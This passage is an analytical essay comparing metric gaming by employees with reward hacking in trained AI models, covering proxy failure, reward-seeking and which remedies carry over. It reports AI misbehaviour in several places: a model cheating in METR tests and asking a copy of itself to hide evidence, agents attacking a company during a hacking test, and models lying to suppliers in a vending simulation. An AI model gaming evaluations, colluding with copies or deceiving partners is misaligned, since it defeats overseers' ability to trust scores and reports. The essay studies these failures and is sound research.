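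Cheating doesn't always change a score so much. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions, from 53.1% to 53.0% after better detection found three more cases. The change was small because the score is an average over so many questions, whereas a time horizon can depend largely on a few long tasks.

METR tested a finished model that wasn't learning from METR's scores, so its tendency to cheat must have come from earlier training, the instructions, or both. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. But when a model uses a method that the task clearly forbids, the instructions are probably not the cause. In Vending-Bench, by contrast, the instructions practically encouraged bad behaviour. In August 2026 METR reported that OpenAI agents that attacked another company during a test of hacking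 skills seemed to focus mainly on how the test was scored.

METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because a developer that can catch this may also catch more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI avoids penalising the model for what appears in its written reasoning, which gives the model less reason to hide its intentions there. METR would be more worried if later models showed far less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already told METR that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A fall in detected cheating would therefore be hard to interpret, just as Wells Fargo's 1% dismissal rate didn't show that the other 99% of its staff were honest.

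## Which parts of the comparison between staff and AI hold

Anyone who uses call centres and banks to predict what trained models will do is arguing by analogy. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Rewarding an imperfect measure distorts what staff do.
2. Developers train models by rewarding imperfect measures.
3. So training distorts what models do.

The claim about staff is too strong. The Dutch call centre's bonus didn't measurably raise its average survey score, most of the fundraisers studied by Nagin and colleagues invented few or no pledges, and Steenburgh's office-equipment salespeople seem mostly to have worked harder. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that distortion is likely when staff can easily raise the number themselves and nobody checks. Fundraisers who saw no audits were in that position, and Wells Fargo's bankers were too, much of the time.

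The claim about developers is better supported. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons why contracts leave things out with the reasons why rewards do. Neither managers nor developers can think of every situation, and writing rules for the ones they do think of costs time and money. Contracts leave out terms that a court couldn't verify, just as developers leave out rewards that nobody knows how to build. Some gaps are deliberate, because both sides expect to revise the terms later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

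Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy add in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewards often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. For example, a judge who thinks thorough answers tend to be long may reward length. In some cases, though, the measure is the goal, as when a chess program is rewarded for winning.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires that whatever makes staff distort their work is present in training. Fear of dismissal, which often seems to have been the cause at Wells Fargo, would not support the conclusion, because a model has no job to lose. The conclusion does follow if staff distort their work only because feedback favours whatever raises the number.

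### What the staff cases still add

Experiments on models now directly support the claim that training on imperfect rewards distorts them, so the staff evidence, which once mattered a great deal, now adds little. Suppose one person starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the claim is true, and another, impressed by the staff cases, starts at 70%. If the experimental results are 50 times more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, the two end up at about 96% and 99%.

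The comparison is still useful for deciding what to check. The IRS moved a badly performing phone line out of its main measure, and a Wells Fargo branch removed customers' phone numbers to keep those customers out of a survey. Someone who knows these cases will ask which conversations a seller leaves out of its AI agent's resolution rate, and whether a returning customer counts as a new problem.

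The cases also show how people behave when they are responsible for a measure. Wells Fargo's executives had their own reasons to want the cross-sell metric to rise, whereas experiments on training usually treat the developer as a neutral observer. AI companies also have managers with targets, and they use test scores to sell their products. The evidence about staff can be applied to the people at these companies without an analogy between humans and machines.

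The staff cases can't supply a rate, because the share of bankers who cheated gives no indication of how often a model will.

### One mechanism for rats, peacocks and models

John and colleagues argue that a single mechanism, which they call proxy failure, operates in organisations, biology and AI, and can do so without anyone intending it. Their first example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials afraid of plague paid people for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent per tail instead. Rats without tails soon appeared around the city, perhaps because people had left them alive to breed, and some residents farmed rats for the reward. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their rats, which were now worthless.

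In their account, a *regulator* pursues a *goal* by giving *agents* feedback based on a *proxy*. The table adds a call centre to three of their examples.

| Role | Hanoi | Peafowl | Call centre | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Colonial government | Peahens choosing mates | Manager | Design of the AI system |
| Goal | Fewer rats | Healthy offspring | Solved problems | What the developer wants |
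| Agent | Residents | Peacocks | Workers | Possible strategies |
| Proxy | Rat tails | Showy tail feathers | Short calls | Reward |

The agents in the AI column are the strategies a model might use, and strategies don't want anything. John and colleagues require only that an agent has several ways to produce the proxy and that feedback can affect which becomes common. On this view, training on a reward is more like replacing staff than paying them a bonus.

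Suppose 5 of a call centre's 100 workers always transfer hard calls, and nobody changes their habits. Each quarter, the centre dismisses people with long calls and hires people like those with short calls, which doubles the ratio of transferrers to other workers. Transferrers make up about 63% of the staff after five quarters and 93% after eight. The average call gets much shorter, but no individual has responded to the target or tried to cheat.

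John and colleagues think a pressure towards failure arises under two conditions. Agents must gain or lose according to the proxy, and the system must be complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that don't depend on the goal. They also explain why regulators rarely do without proxies. A regulator usually can't observe the goal directly, can't foresee every consequence of an action, and has to rank options to choose between them.

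The pressure doesn't guarantee failure, because something may counteract it. In one of their examples, a company wants profit, so it judges its sales department on revenue, and the department judges its staff on the number of calls they make. Staff cut calls short to fit more in, even when a longer call would be more likely to end in a sale. If this does enough damage, the company must correct it or go bankrupt.

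Correction by competition can be very slow. Wells Fargo's misconduct lasted 14 years, and the bank is still in business. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update after three days, but the flattery was noticeable. Competition would be much slower to correct a model whose mistakes customers can't see.

A theory that combines a pressure with unspecified constraints is also hard to refute, because the pressure can explain any proxy that fails and a constraint can explain any that survives. To test it, someone would have to identify the constraints in advance and predict which proxies will fail. John and colleagues do expect more failures in more complex systems, but they acknowledge that this needs rigorous testing and that they don't know what a formal model of their mechanism would look like.

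They have therefore shown that many failures share a structure, but not that the failures share a mechanism. The shared structure is enough to explain how a measure can fail without any cheating, as happened with the British money supply and with the legal model that Sahoo and Shenk trained.

### What the critics say

The journal published 20 commentaries on the article, followed by a reply in which John and colleagues set out and answer the main objections.

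Several objections concern whose goal counts. Nonacs argues that a peahen who picks a showy mate may not be making a mistake, because her sons will inherit his tail and attract mates themselves. If that is her real goal, her choice has not failed. Pernu thinks talk of goals and agents is misleading, and would instead use the engineering theory of control systems and judge failure by the aims of the larger system.

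John and colleagues reply that what counts as failure always depends on which regulator, goal and agent one has in mind, and that no single choice is correct. They also doubt that the larger system's aims should always take priority, since a company can profit by getting people addicted to its products. This seems right, and it matters for AI support agents. When an annoyed customer gives up and the seller bills for a resolution, the seller benefits from the measure even though the customer wasn't helped.

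Fernández-Dols blames the goals, arguing that an ideal such as justice is unattainable and that measures of it survive because they give an illusion of progress. John and colleagues accept that this happens but think a measure can also bring a worthwhile ideal closer. Fernández-Dols's objection has less force in a call centre, where a goal such as getting a customer's broadband working can be fully met.

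Bartlett raises the objection most relevant to the comparison with AI when he warns against equating the selection of actions with the selection of traits. A fundraiser who invents a pledge can choose differently tomorrow, whereas a peacock doesn't choose its tail. John and colleagues reply that they claim only that the two processes work in similar ways, which allows for important differences. That reply defends their general theory, but it also means the theory can't show that a remedy designed for people who choose their actions will work on traits that training has selected.

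Kapeller and colleagues point out that proxies can fail in other ways. In response, John and colleagues distinguish *closed* failure, where pursuing the proxy makes it worse, from *open* failure, where the proxy was poor for some other reason. They call the distinction essential because relying more on the proxy tends to do harm when the failure is closed but may help when it is open. For instance, if quotas do little against discrimination because they cover few people, extending them might help.

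The legal model shows the limits of that advice. Its proxy was poor from the start, yet more training still led to fewer correct answers. Whatever makes a proxy imperfect, a manager or developer needs to know whether raising it still advances the goal before relying on it more heavily.

### Staff arrive with goals of their own

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a "seemingly critical difference" between employees and AI systems. Employees have interests of their own before they sign a contract, so an employer has to give them a reason to put its interests first. A developer sets the AI system's goal, so in principle their goals match. But if the reward the developer wrote down differs from what the developer wants, the system can earn a high reward at the developer's expense. This recreates the conflict of interest, even though the system started with no interests of its own.

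People's existing goals also restrain them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room and one day finds a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks round the vase because she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over.

Telling the robot to disturb as little as possible wouldn't solve the problem. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, breaking the vase may be right, unless those people consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and that treat the predicted condemnation as a reason against those actions.

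They were writing in 2018. Predicting what people will disapprove of looks much easier now, because developers first train language models on huge amounts of human writing, which includes a great deal on that subject. Getting a model to act on those predictions seems harder. For example, Claude Opus 5 proposed price floors in the vending-machine simulation despite knowing that they could be illegal.

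Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield report no test of their proposal, and it could create a new proxy. If a developer rewards a model for avoiding predicted condemnation, training will favour actions that the predictor wrongly classifies as acceptable.

Staff and AI systems also differ in what remains after an incentive ends. A fundraiser who invents pledges only while nobody is checking can stop when audits resume. Training changes the model itself, so what it has learned can persist after the reward stops, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests suggests. Staff form habits too, but they can usually explain what they were told to aim for and decide to do something else.

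### Does a model seek its reward?

Staff generally know what their bonus depends on, but a model may have no representation of its reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that training on a reward doesn't generally produce a *reward optimizer*, a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

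Suppose a developer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot led to that result, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot learns that pressing the button changes it. Turner sees no reason why the robot would then seize the button, because its training has strengthened an interest in rubbish but not in buttons.

Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing a system that pursues it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot earns a reward only for reaching a certain spot, and that spot always contains the only red object, training favours heading for red objects just as strongly.

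Critics mostly dispute how widely this applies. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the essayist Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of training methods. The clearest cases are systems that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Turner added a note to his essay in 2023 limiting its claim to methods that adjust a model's behaviour directly, without such planning. Those methods include common ways of training language models, but the note leaves open what more capable systems will do. Other readers suggested separating what the training algorithm maximises from what the trained model pursues, which seems to resolve much of the dispute.

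Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments, which assumed that a system would learn about reward too late for reward to become its main aim. Language models have read about reward before this kind of training begins. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it by itself. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. That is reassuring about direct tampering but doesn't rule out subtler ways of seeking reward.

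Most known reward hacking fits either view, because training can strengthen behaviour such as padding answers or writing a program that passes only the visible test, even if the model has no interest in the score. Hacking without that interest is closer to surrogation than to inventing pledges, although a person who surrogates usually understood the goal at some point. Some cases look more like an interest in the score itself, such as the OpenAI agents that seemed preoccupied with how their hacking test worked, but that test's score may not have been the reward they received in training.

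The fundraising experiment suggests a way to tell whether a model seeks reward or simply has a habit of padding its answers. A model that seeks reward should behave differently when it has good evidence that nobody will score its answer, as the fundraisers who saw no audits did, while a model with the habit should pad either way. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because training can also produce a habit that appears only when a request looks like a test.

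### One model in every seat

Some employees are more honest than others, but copies of a model share the same faults. Suppose a company hires 100 salespeople, each with a 5% chance of being willing to invent sales. It will probably end up with about five such people, and almost certainly no more than 15. If it instead runs 100 copies of one model, and the model has a 5% chance of having this fault, there is a 95% chance that no copy has it and a 5% chance that they all do. The expected number is five in both cases, but only with the model is there a realistic risk that the whole sales force is affected.

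A fault that all copies of a model share is also easier to find. If a worker invents one sale in 100, a company must check about 300 of that person's sales to have a 95% chance of finding an invented one. For 100 workers, that means 30,000 checks. For 100 copies of a model with the same instructions and similar customers, 300 checks in total are enough, and one successful repair fixes every copy. But the company shouldn't rely on another copy of the same model to do the checking, because it may share the fault.

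### More attempts, and the chance to repeat them

Training can try far more strategies than a workforce can. Suppose a person or model that isn't looking for a certain loophole finds it once in a million attempts. A fundraiser who takes 8,000 pledges a year has less than a 1% chance of finding it that year. A model that produces ten million answers during training will find it about ten times, and each time the training algorithm can make the model more likely to use it again.

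This comparison exaggerates the difference, because people don't search for loopholes at random. They think about how their bonus works and pass tricks on to colleagues. Models can also work out loopholes by reasoning. Training probably has the greatest advantage in finding exploits so strange that nobody would have thought of them, which are also the ones a developer is least likely to have guarded against.

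But developers can rerun training with one thing changed, which the fundraising company couldn't do with its callers. For example, training the legal model again with the answer on the first line could show whether it had learned to avoid answering or just ran out of room. Repeating the training can be very expensive for the largest models, though, and outsiders usually can't do it.

Developers can also inspect a model's internal values and its written reasoning, while an employer can't look inside a worker's head. This advantage may be smaller than it seems, because both kinds of evidence are hard to interpret. If a model writes that it will do something "to get higher reward", it may want the reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way people write about AI.

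### Which remedies carry over

A remedy that works on staff may work on models for a different reason, or fail because the reason no longer applies.

| Remedy | Evidence with staff | Evidence with models | Does the evidence support carrying it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Suspicious pledges rose when callers saw no audits | Accuracy checks during training showed the legal model getting worse | Yes for finding faults, but deterrence is untested |
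| More measures | Less surrogation, but bankers faked several signs that customers used their accounts | Combined reward models reduced reward hacking without ending it | Partly, if the measures have different errors |
| Hidden measures | Little direct evidence | Separate measures of the goal revealed overoptimisation | Only for measures kept out of training |
| Weaker incentives | Mostly theory, plus bigger discounts when a deal earned more commission | Stopping early avoided overoptimisation | Yes, though for a different reason |
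| Dropping the target | Misconduct ended at Wells Fargo, which made many other changes too | OpenAI withdrew a flattering update that combined several changes | Weakly, and the model may need retraining |

Audits deter staff because people can imagine getting caught. A model with no representation of the audit can't respond to the threat, but a developer can build the audit into training by subtracting a penalty whenever a check finds an exploit. Training responds to average reward, so rare checks with large penalties could in theory replace frequent ones, and a model wouldn't resent the penalties as staff might. In practice, rare checks seldom find rare exploits. If an exploit occurs in one answer in 1,000 and the developer checks 2% of answers, a check will find it about once in 50,000 answers.

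Keeping a measure secret can stop staff from aiming at it, but a reward shapes a model even if the model has no information about it. It helps to leave the measure out of training, though it can still become a target if developers use it to choose which version to release. Suppose 20 versions of a model are equally good, and luck typically moves their test scores up or down by 2 points. On average, the top scorer will look almost 4 points better than it is, so the developer needs a fresh test to judge it.

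Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe another kind of hiding, in which developers withhold information from the learning system. In one experiment they cite, a system did better on unfamiliar data when its designers hid which setting each training example came from. This result supports withholding misleading clues, but it isn't evidence for keeping targets secret.

Economists recommend weaker incentives when a proxy is imperfect, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield extend this to AI. If developers can measure a self-driving car's speed well but its consideration for other drivers only poorly, they may need to reward speed less than they could. However, weakening an incentive works differently in training. Halving a bonus weakens the incentive for workers because they weigh the bonus against tiredness and other things they care about. If training uses only one reward, halving every score leaves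 the same answers ranked highest. To weaken the incentive, the developer must train for less time, or give the reward less weight relative to another reward or a penalty.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss a remedy that economists call selling the firm to the agent. An employee who owns the business receives all its profit and has no reason to fake a sale. The equivalent for an AI system would be a reward based on wider results. A system for tagging photographs, for example, might also be rewarded or penalised according to the social network's growth and press coverage. This remedy may be limited because a company's profit is itself a poor proxy for how it treats other people. In the vending-machine simulation, the goal was the whole business's bank balance, and some models still lied to suppliers.

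If staff do something only because they are paid to hit a target, dropping the target changes their behaviour immediately. Removing a reward from a model's next round of training doesn't undo the effects of the previous round. But a developer can go back to an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, whereas Wells Fargo couldn't restore its bankers to how they were before the sales goals.

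John and colleagues consider one remedy unique to people, which is to encourage their own commitment to the goal, for example through a company mission that staff believe in. Something similar may work on models, since Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using loopholes in the airline test once the policy explained its purpose. This shows that explaining a goal can change a model's behaviour without any change to its reward, though it doesn't show that the model cared about the airline's purpose.
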